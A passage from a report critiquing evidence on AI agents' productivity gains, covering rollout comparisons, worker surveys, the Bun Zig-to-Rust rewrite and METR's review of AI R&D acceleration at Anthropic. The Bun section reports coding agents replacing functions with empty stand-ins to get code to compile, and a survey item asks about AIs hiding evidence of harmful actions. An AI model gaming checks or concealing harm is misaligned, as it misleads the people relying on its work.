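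The result is close to Chen and Stratton's 23% increase in pull requests, but Microsoft counted only those that developers had merged, usually after a review. Review therefore did not block all the extra work at Microsoft. Engineers who used the agents in the first week may have been few enough that their colleagues could review the extra pull requests, and a company that gives agents to everybody might see longer delays. The study did not measure finished tasks or projects.

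Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated the gain at 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The intervals overlap widely, so the gain may have held steady or begun to fade.

They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used it on at least five days. This comparison removes lasting differences between engineers, but not differences between the same engineer's weeks. Suppose an engineer uses an agent every working day, merges one pull request a day, and gains nothing from the agent. A full week would have five days of use and five pull requests, and a week with two days off would have three of each, so the agent would appear to raise output by two thirds.

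Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, reduced this problem by controlling for the time each engineer spent coding and using a web browser. They observed 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks and found that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it. Days off can't explain much of that difference, but easier tasks could, because an engineer who spends a full week on one difficult bug may have little to merge and few uses for Copilot.

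For this reason, Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat their week-by-week results as an association. They also warn that counts of merged pull requests favor small, frequent changes and may miss declines in quality, and that results from 16 weeks at one company may not apply elsewhere. All three work for Microsoft and acknowledge that it sells AI tools and encourages their use.

The researchers' conflict of interest matters most when they compare the two agents, because Microsoft sells Copilot CLI and buys Claude Code. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced internally that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licenses. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it, while those who used only Claude Code merged 11.4% more. Engineers may have used the two agents for different kinds of work, as the researchers suggest, so these figures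 are weak evidence about which one is better.

### Groups defined by later use

A Microsoft Research study from August 2026 used difference-in-differences to examine activity in Microsoft 365 programs. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions*, people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, or about once per working day, increased their actions in productivity programs by 21.2% and their communication actions by 7.1%. Because this group was defined by what people did after adoption, the comparison can create an apparent effect where there is none.

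Suppose 1,000 employees each perform 100 actions a day and then receive an AI tool that makes no difference to their work. Over the next 20 weeks, 500 of them happen to get busier and perform 120 actions a day, while the other 500 drop to 80. Busy people open every program more often, including the AI tool, so 160 of the busier employees pass the threshold, compared with 40 of the others.

The 200 heavy users now average 112 actions, a rise of 12. The remaining 800 average 97, a fall of 3. Difference-in-differences estimates an effect of 15 actions, or 15%, even though the tool did nothing. Comparing earlier trends would not reveal the error, because all 1,000 employees had the same record before they received the tool.

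Part of the 21.2% may be a real effect, but we can't tell how much because of how heavy users were defined. The smaller rise in communication doesn't settle this, since a busy period of writing reports could produce the same pattern. It would be safer to define the groups by the date people received access and to include everyone who then ignored the tool. Dillon and colleagues avoided this error by using the license lottery to estimate the effect on regular Copilot users.

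### Code quality in open-source projects

The definition of an adopter also affects evidence on quality. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* examines public software projects from January 2024 to November 2025. It dates adoption to the month of a project's first pull request from an agent and includes only adopters with at least ten such pull requests. It matches 401 adopters that were new to AI tools with 606 projects that had the same main programming language and similar recent activity. It also matches 117 adopters that already used AI in their code editors with 73 similar projects.

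In the projects new to AI, commits were 111% above the estimated counterfactual in the month of adoption, compared with an average of 36% over the whole period after adoption. Part of this early peak probably comes from how adoption is defined, because a project can adopt an agent only in a month when somebody is working on it. Requiring ten pull requests also excludes projects that became inactive soon after trying an agent, which makes the lasting gain in speed look larger.

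These problems are less likely to explain the change in quality. Code complexity in the projects new to AI was 21% above the counterfactual in the month of adoption and about 49% above it five months later. The estimates adjust for the amount of code, so the increase should not just reflect larger projects. In the projects that already used AI, complexity remained higher while commits fell to about 35% below the counterfactual after six months. The agents may have given those projects no lasting gain in speed and left them with code that was harder to maintain.

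However, two months before an agent's first pull request, code in the projects that already used AI was significantly more complex than expected. The agent could not have caused this difference unless developers had been using it without leaving a trace. The researchers acknowledge several such differences before adoption and call them concerning, although they found no sustained trend. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that agents made code more complex, especially in projects new to AI, but weak evidence of exactly how much. It also covers agents from 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code.

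### A date that nobody chose

Sometimes an outside event changes access to a model on a date users didn't choose. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

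Before the suspension, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests listed Fable 5 as the model used. During the suspension, only 0.9% did, and most pull requests listed Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua measured the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised it by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

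The suspension largely solves the problem of self-chosen dates, but the share of pull requests merged within a week could hardly have shown whether the model was better. These developers already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week before Fable 5 came out, so that share could rise by at most 7.3 percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that a developer accepted their own work. A better model could have produced more useful or more reliable code without changing how often that happened.

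The number of pull requests did not fall during the suspension either. The developers opened 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended, but Hua had no reliable comparison group for this outcome. The study gives good evidence that losing the stronger model for 19 days did not greatly reduce the merge rate. It does not support its title's broader claim about how much work got done. It also cannot measure the effect of having an agent at all, because the developers still had Opus 4.8.

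### Checking a claim based on a rollout

Suppose a seller reports that support desks that adopted its agent in March now spend 15% less staff time per enquiry than desks that haven't. A buyer should ask for both groups' monthly figures for at least a year before March. The seller should show the difference between the groups with confidence intervals, because saying that earlier trends "did not differ significantly" may only mean that the study was small.

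The seller can then repeat the calculation with a placebo date, such as the previous September, when no desk had the agent, so the estimate should be close to zero. If its interval runs from −12% to 12%, the test is too imprecise to support a claimed effect of 15%. Hua's study ran a similar check by comparing the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5 came out. The developers had no access to Fable 5 in either period, but the estimated difference was −2.6 points (confidence interval −6.2 to 1.1), larger in magnitude than the main result of 1.4 points.

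Outcomes that the agent should not affect can reveal other changes that happened at the time of adoption. For example, an agent that answers messages should have little effect on how many customers have a new problem. If new enquiries fell only at the desks that adopted it, their firms may have fixed a faulty product in the same month. Researchers need to choose these outcomes carefully because an agent can have indirect effects, as the one at Alibaba did on the chats left to humans.

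Chen and Stratton's employment results provide a rough check of this kind. If firms had adopted agents because they were expanding, their total employment should have grown faster after adoption than employment at other firms. The estimated effect was close to zero, and the study ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%. Agents might also reduce hiring, which could have hidden the growth from expansion, but only if the two effects happened to be about the same size.

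Finally, the buyer should ask which desks count as adopters. Suppose ten desks bought the agent in March. The agent cut staff time by 15% at six of them and raised it by 10% at the other four, which cancelled their contracts in June. A seller that counts only current customers can truthfully report a saving of 15%. Across all ten desks, the average saving was 5%.

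## Asking people: adoption surveys and self-reported gains

Many published figures on who uses AI and what they gain from it come from surveys, because a survey takes a few weeks, while a trial or a comparison of rollout dates can take months and needs good records.

These surveys often mix up whether someone uses an agent, how much they use it, and what difference it makes. A support desk's manager knows whether the firm has bought an agent. Its employees know roughly how many enquiries they took over from the agent yesterday, though the agent's logs would be more accurate. Nobody knows how long the month's enquiries would have taken without the agent. Only employees who did the job before it arrived can guess, and they have to remember their old handling times and allow for any change in the enquiries since then.

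Managers can also be wrong about whether their staff use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, software developers and customer support specialists. Where employers did not encourage the use of AI chatbots, provide one or offer training, about 41% of workers had still used one at work. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one at work at least once, but only 28% used one daily. Either figure could be reported as the share of these workers who use AI.

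### Why adoption rates differ

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Because the question covers every kind of AI, the share of firms using agents must be lower.

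Surveys of workers show much higher rates of AI use than surveys of firms. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms used AI.

Both figures could be right. Suppose one firm with 910 employees uses agents and nine firms with 10 employees each do not. Adoption is 10% if we count firms, but 91% of employees work for a firm that uses agents. If only 20 people at the large firm use agents, 2% of all employees are users.

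Large American firms use AI more than small ones. In May 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

The paper also found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but did not count themselves as users. Weighted by employment, the 23% becomes 41%, which is the share of employees at firms where somebody uses AI for a task. The Federal Reserve's figure is also 41%, but it is the share of workers who use AI themselves. Both figures could be exactly right for the same workforce only if everyone at those firms used AI. More likely, employers overlook some of the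 use, or the two surveys cover different workers.

Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it to draft emails might have answered no. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, blamed this question for official rates that had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. Ramp's own spending data put adoption at 46.6%. But the new question raised the official rate only to about 18%, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap between 9% and 46.6%. Much of the remaining gap is probably there because Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. The change in wording also makes it harder to track adoption over time. Poleg, who charts the Census series, marks the change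 as a break so that readers don't mistake the whole jump for growth.

Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares their forecasts with what they reported six months later. According to TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. Firms were less reliable at predicting what AI would do for them, since early adopters' reasons for using it did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

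### A seller's survey of people who already use AI

For its *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), Microsoft surveyed 20,000 workers in ten countries, all of whom already used AI, so the survey can't measure an adoption rate. The closest figure is the 16% of respondents whom Microsoft calls Frontier Professionals. The table compares Microsoft's survey with the official survey and with the survey of American workers by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues in *AI and Time at Work* (2026).

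| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17% to 20% of firms |
| Lazer and colleagues | US workers | AI for work at least once a month | 45% of workers |
| Microsoft | Workers in ten countries who already used AI | Advanced use, including agents for multi-step work | 16% of AI users |

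If 16% of American AI users also met Microsoft's definition, they would make up about 7% of American workers (0.16 × 0.45). The share using agents could be higher, because the definition also requires habits such as rethinking workflows and helping to set shared standards for AI. Someone who uses an agent all day but has none of these habits might not qualify.

Microsoft also reports that AI let 66% of respondents spend more time on high-value work. The sample did not include people who had tried AI and stopped using it. Suppose 100 employees try a tool, 40 find it useless and stop, and 40 of the remaining 60 say it gives them more time for valuable work. The seller can report that 67% of current users benefited, although only 40% of the people who tried the tool did.

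Another 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. Some would have said so without AI, because people learn and change jobs. Microsoft also concludes that culture, manager support and other organizational factors account for twice as much of AI's reported impact as individual effort does. If the same people rated both their workplace and AI's impact, part of this link may come from contented employees rating everything highly.

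### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked how large the gain was. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders or managers. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months, and half regularly used Claude Code.

To measure value rather than speed, METR asked respondents for three estimates. The first was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. If AI had doubled the value of someone's work, they should answer two months, about two copies and one half.

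The median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times in value, depending on the question, and 3 times in speed. METR had expected the gain in speed to be higher, since people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick. For one of the value questions, respondents also estimated past and future gains. Their median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

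These medians come from an unusual group. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts, and paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Suppose a researcher emails 10,000 people, and AI increases the value of work 3x for 1,000 enthusiasts and 1.2x for everyone else. If 100 enthusiasts and 100 of the others reply accurately, the response rate is 2% and the average reported gain is 2.1x, but the true average across all 10,000 is 1.38x.

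METR looked closely at the seven people who reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the answers of two others because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was in quantity or speed rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

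Seven exaggerated answers out of 349 barely affect the median, but they can distort the total. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of American workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and that these workers accounted for more than half of the reported hours saved. If they had reported twice their true savings, the total for all workers would be at least a third too high.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

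METR looked for careless answers by giving responses points for contradictions, such as claiming longer experience with agents than with AI tools of any kind. It removed 10 of the 359 responses for having too many points. Only about a third of the responses had no points, and the most common problem was percentages of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Most of the main results stay the same under stricter or looser filters, but the median for speed can change.

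Answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated. Answers to the questions about months and about the fraction of value should have matched, but they differed noticeably. Some respondents may have struggled to understand METR's questions.

Even perfect agreement between the answers would not have shown that they were true. An engineer who wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work will answer two months, two copies and one half, and pass every consistency check. METR points out that the median of 1.3 times for March 2025 fits the speedup of about 32% that developers perceived in its trial from that period, but those developers' tasks actually took longer with AI.

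METR knows of no other study that surveyed and tested the same people on the same measure. So nobody can say how far to discount self-reported gains in general, and a discount based on results from early 2025 might be wrong for today's much better tools. METR considers its medians plausible but suspects people would give lower numbers if they thought for longer.

METR's survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. This is consistent with a large gain but is weak evidence for one, because no money changed hands, METR used a language model to estimate most of the salaries, and a worker's employer usually receives much of the benefit.

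### What people in AI companies believe

METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group in its survey. One explanation, which METR thinks slightly more likely than the alternatives, is that they knew about the early-2025 trial and corrected their answers toward the truth. They may instead have corrected too far, or AI may help less with the work they do. If the trial did influence them, their answers partly reflect what they had read about other people's work.

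Anthropic's staff report unusually large gains from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of them said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Part of this difference is probably real. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that employees' measured output rose as they adopted new tools. But the staff also build and sell the product, and the survey alone cannot separate better results from greater enthusiasm.

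The two groups also answered under different conditions. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the 10,980 American adults came from an opt-in online panel, while the 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Between 12% and 21% of the American adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. If 20% chose "don't know" on the question about time, the 26% who reported a fourfold speedup would be only 21% of the people asked. The employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

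### Linking answers to pay and employment records

A survey is more informative when researchers can compare the answers with independent records. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, which invited 115,000 workers to each of two survey rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 (roughly 22%) gave complete answers each time. The researchers randomly varied the reward for taking part and found that the results did not depend on how willing people were to respond. They could also match every respondent to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

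Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4% more if it did not. Records show that the users were already earning more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but a researcher relying on a survey question about income could have mistaken the gap for a benefit of AI. Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. They found no significant effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

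Those people may still have saved the time. Someone who finishes a report an hour early and starts on the next one works the same hours for the same salary, and 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. The researchers had no company revenue figures after 2022, so they could not test whether employers gained. The study is weak evidence against higher productivity, but good evidence that reported time savings did not soon lead to higher pay or shorter recorded hours. It covers chatbots up to the end of 2024, and today's agents may have larger effects.

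The workers' own reports were consistent with this, as 97.7% of chatbot users said that AI had not affected their earnings. People seem to judge an effect better when they can look at a payslip than when they have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI.

Researchers can also use linked records to test explanations for changes in employment. In Denmark, the share of jobs held by early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points in occupations exposed to AI. But the share did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, chatbot use at those workplaces could explain at most about 0.14 points of the fall (0.43 × 0.33). This comparison would not capture firms that had not yet adopted AI but stopped hiring because they expected it to improve.

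### When a survey is worth running

METR defends surveys as a flawed but useful addition to other methods. Surveys are cheap, reach many kinds of workers and are easy to run inside AI companies. Trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because participants lose more time when they work without it.

Surveys can also cover things that other methods miss. METR asked people what permissions they gave their agents, how they reviewed the output, and whether an AI had taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence. Respondents cannot report harm that nobody noticed, but they may report cases that no log or complaint recorded. Even a company with detailed logs may need surveys. Anthropic launched one in April 2026 because, according to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside user sessions.

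METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about gains across a company, since they may give less biased answers than the people using the tools. That is worth trying, but managers can't see what would have happened without the tool either, and some of them chose it. In METR's early-2025 trial, the estimates from economists and machine learning specialists were further from the truth than those from the developers.

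### Writing and reading the questions

A good question asks about something the respondent has seen, within a period they can remember. For the support desk, the firm could replace vague questions with specific ones:

| Vague question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Do you use AI agents? | In the past two weeks, has any software here answered a customer without a person approving each step? |
| How often do you use the agent? | On how many of your last five working days did you take over an enquiry from it? |
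| Does the agent save you time? | How many minutes did you spend on the last enquiry you took over, including reading the agent's messages? |
| Has the agent made the team more productive? | If we switched the agent off next month, how many extra hours would the team need for the same enquiries? |

Answers to the last question are still guesses, but the firm can check them by switching the agent off for a month at a few randomly chosen desks. METR similarly suggests that when surveys ask people what they would give up to keep their AI tools, some respondents should have the tools taken away. People may answer more carefully if they know this could happen.

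The firm should also put the same questions to the same people before it deploys the agent, so the comparison doesn't depend on memory. It should keep the survey short, because many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue. It should also let respondents answer "don't know" and publish how many did.

Readers of a survey need to know the exact wording of its questions, the number of people invited and the rule for who could take part. For example, a seller might report that 80% of users say its agent saves them time, based on 200 replies to 2,000 invitations. That means 160 people said it saves them time, but the seller knows almost nothing about the 1,800 who did not reply.

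## Reading case studies and companies' own accounts

A case study describes what happened when one organization used an agent for one purpose. It can prove that agents are able to do a job, since one success is enough to show that. A good case study also explains how people organized the work and where it went wrong, which averages don't show.

One case cannot show how often agents succeed or how much they help on average. Suppose agents succeed at 2% of very large software projects, and 200 firms each try using an agent for one such project. There is a 98% chance that at least one firm succeeds, and a firm that succeeds is the most likely to write about it. A reader could not tell from its article whether the success rate was 2% or 80%.

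### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun is a program for running and testing JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude Code to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May.

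Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. Bun's existing test suite, with more than a million checks, worked with either version of the program. Sumner merged the new code after it passed every test on all six platforms.

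The account is also useful because it reports failures that other firms planning a rewrite could learn from. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that changed shared files. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner fixed such problems by changing the instructions rather than the code. A firm without a test suite as thorough as Bun's might not notice the empty functions until customers reported problems. The speed of the rewrite is also a poor guide to how quickly agents could build a new product, because there would be no working program to check their code against.

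Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, with no new features or bug fixes in the meantime. At 230 working days a year, that is 690 days of work, about 63 times the 11 days Sumner spent. But Sumner also writes that the team would never have done this, and would realistically have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. The factor of 63 is therefore uplift on a new task, which can be far larger than the gain in value. To estimate that gain, Sumner would have to compare the new version with the old one after several more years of those repairs.

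Even the estimate of a year could be far off. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical rewrite that is estimated at nine months but can take more than two years, because the team keeps adding features to the old program. Sumner assumed a freeze on new features, which would avoid that problem. Sumner also has a stake in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and supplied a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the work. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting salaries.

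The 11 days cover only the work done before Sumner merged the code. Nearly eight weeks later, the Rust version was still available only as a preview, and the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known regressions (features that the rewrite had broken). If this follow-up took 100 working days, the factor of 63 would fall to about 7, even assuming that a rewrite by hand would have needed the same 100 days ((690 + 100)/(11 + 100)).

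Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. Comparing that number with the 19 new bugs would unfairly favor the rewrite, because users had years to find the old bugs and less than two months to find the new ones.

Extra maintenance could easily cost more than the $165,000 AI bill. If the new code were so hard to follow that the team needed two more engineers at $200,000 a year each, their pay would exceed that bill within five months. If the code were easier to maintain than the old version, the savings could be just as large. The team could find out which happened by comparing faults and repair time in the year before the rewrite with those in the year after.

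Outsiders can check parts of such an account. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June 17 and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet officially out. This supports the claim that Anthropic uses the new version, but not Sumner's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand.

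According to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, Sumner saw a "very high chance" on May 9 of throwing all the code out, when 99.8% of the tests were passing. If that had happened, Sumner would have had much less reason to publish a detailed account of the project, including its costs.

### Interviews with a seller's customers

A collection of cases can reveal patterns that one case cannot, but how researchers chose the cases still matters. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Few of the people interviewed reported layoffs, but many said their companies were hiring less. They also said that AI had often paid off most where a company changed people's jobs and the way it organized work to suit it.

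The 66 interviews covered 58 companies, so at least 50 of the companies had only one interview. Interviews are a good way to learn how a team reorganized its work, which one person can describe. The same person may know that the company hired fewer people, but will find it harder to tell how much of the change came from AI and how much from weak sales. The Jellyfish study found almost no change in total employment after firms adopted agents, but some of those firms may have slowed their hiring.

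Like Microsoft's survey of AI users, these interviews leave out those who gave up on the product or never bought it. This could affect the finding about reorganization. Suppose 100 companies reorganize around AI, and 30 gain a lot while 70 lose money and cancel. Another 100 companies change nothing, gain a little and remain customers. Interviews with the remaining customers would show that all the largest gains came from reorganizing, although most companies that reorganized lost money. Anthropic's finding may still be right, but testing it would require interviewing former customers too.

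Other executives are less satisfied. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner for human resources executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought. Several people in the article also argue that companies need to redesign how they work, but some of them are consultants who sell help with such changes. The guests at one dinner are also no more representative than Anthropic's customers.

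### Do 95% of company AI pilots fail?

Negative claims need the same scrutiny. The widely repeated claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these three groups is a random sample of companies or pilots.

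The report's summary gives 5% as the share of pilots that succeeded, but its detailed figures imply a higher share. For AI tools designed for a specific task, 60% of organizations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. A failure rate of 75% is still high, but the 95% implied by the summary also includes organizations that never ran a pilot. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organizations had run a pilot and 40% had put one into use, a success rate of 80%.

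The definition of success was also strict. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A pilot would count as a failure if it saved 5% of staff time but nobody had measured the saving, or if it was promising but still running. The researchers relied on interviews instead of company accounts and described their figures as only directionally accurate. If the 5% success rate refers to the 52 organizations, two or three of them succeeded. For three out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%.

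The report is reasonable evidence that few companies could point to a clear financial gain from specialized AI tools in early 2025, but poor evidence about how often pilots fail, especially with today's agents.

A more recent negative claim has a similar weakness. Peck quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to large American companies outside the technology sector. Slok's evidence is that these companies' profit margins and revenue per worker have been flat. But margins might have fallen without AI, and competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

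### An outside check on Anthropic

Readers can trust a company's account more if someone independent has seen its records. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the work.

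METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4 times.

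The index is a before-and-after comparison whose counterfactual is Anthropic continuing at its earlier pace. METR acknowledges that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, rose by only 8 in the earlier period, and now rise by 15.2. Progress would then be 1.9 times as fast as before but only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, or 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the central estimate. But it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

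With its access, METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly, but did not mention the limit to well-specified tasks. The omission matters because faster progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to open-ended work.

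### What the redactions leave out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine the evidence for this.

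Anthropic argued that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgment. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

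METR could still compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

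The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles progress. A company can therefore have reasons to understate what its AI does as well as to exaggerate it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

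### From eight times more code to research output

Outsiders can still test what a published figure implies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported the eightfold rise in merged code and called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had published its unaudited figures days after filing to go public. Kwa's July 2026 estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in research output starts from the eightfold figure, and readers can vary its assumptions.

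Kwa's simplest result, a 2.83-fold gain, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, but Kwa is unsure of that share. A share of 30% would lower the gain to 1.87-fold, and 70% would raise it to 4.29-fold.

The result depends much less on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers shift time to other work once coding gets faster. Coding falls from 50% to 17% of their time, so to produce eight times as much code, they must write it about 23 times as fast. If code is a good replacement, coding rises to 83% of their time, and they need to write it only 4.8 times as fast. The differences in speed and coding time almost cancel, so research output rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

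Kwa also calculates that the range would fall to between 2.33 and 2.66 times if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. If AI also makes the code 1.83 times as wordy, the range would be between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa assumes in all these estimates that AI helps only with coding. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

When researchers' output rises, a company's progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires multiplying output by about 3.5.

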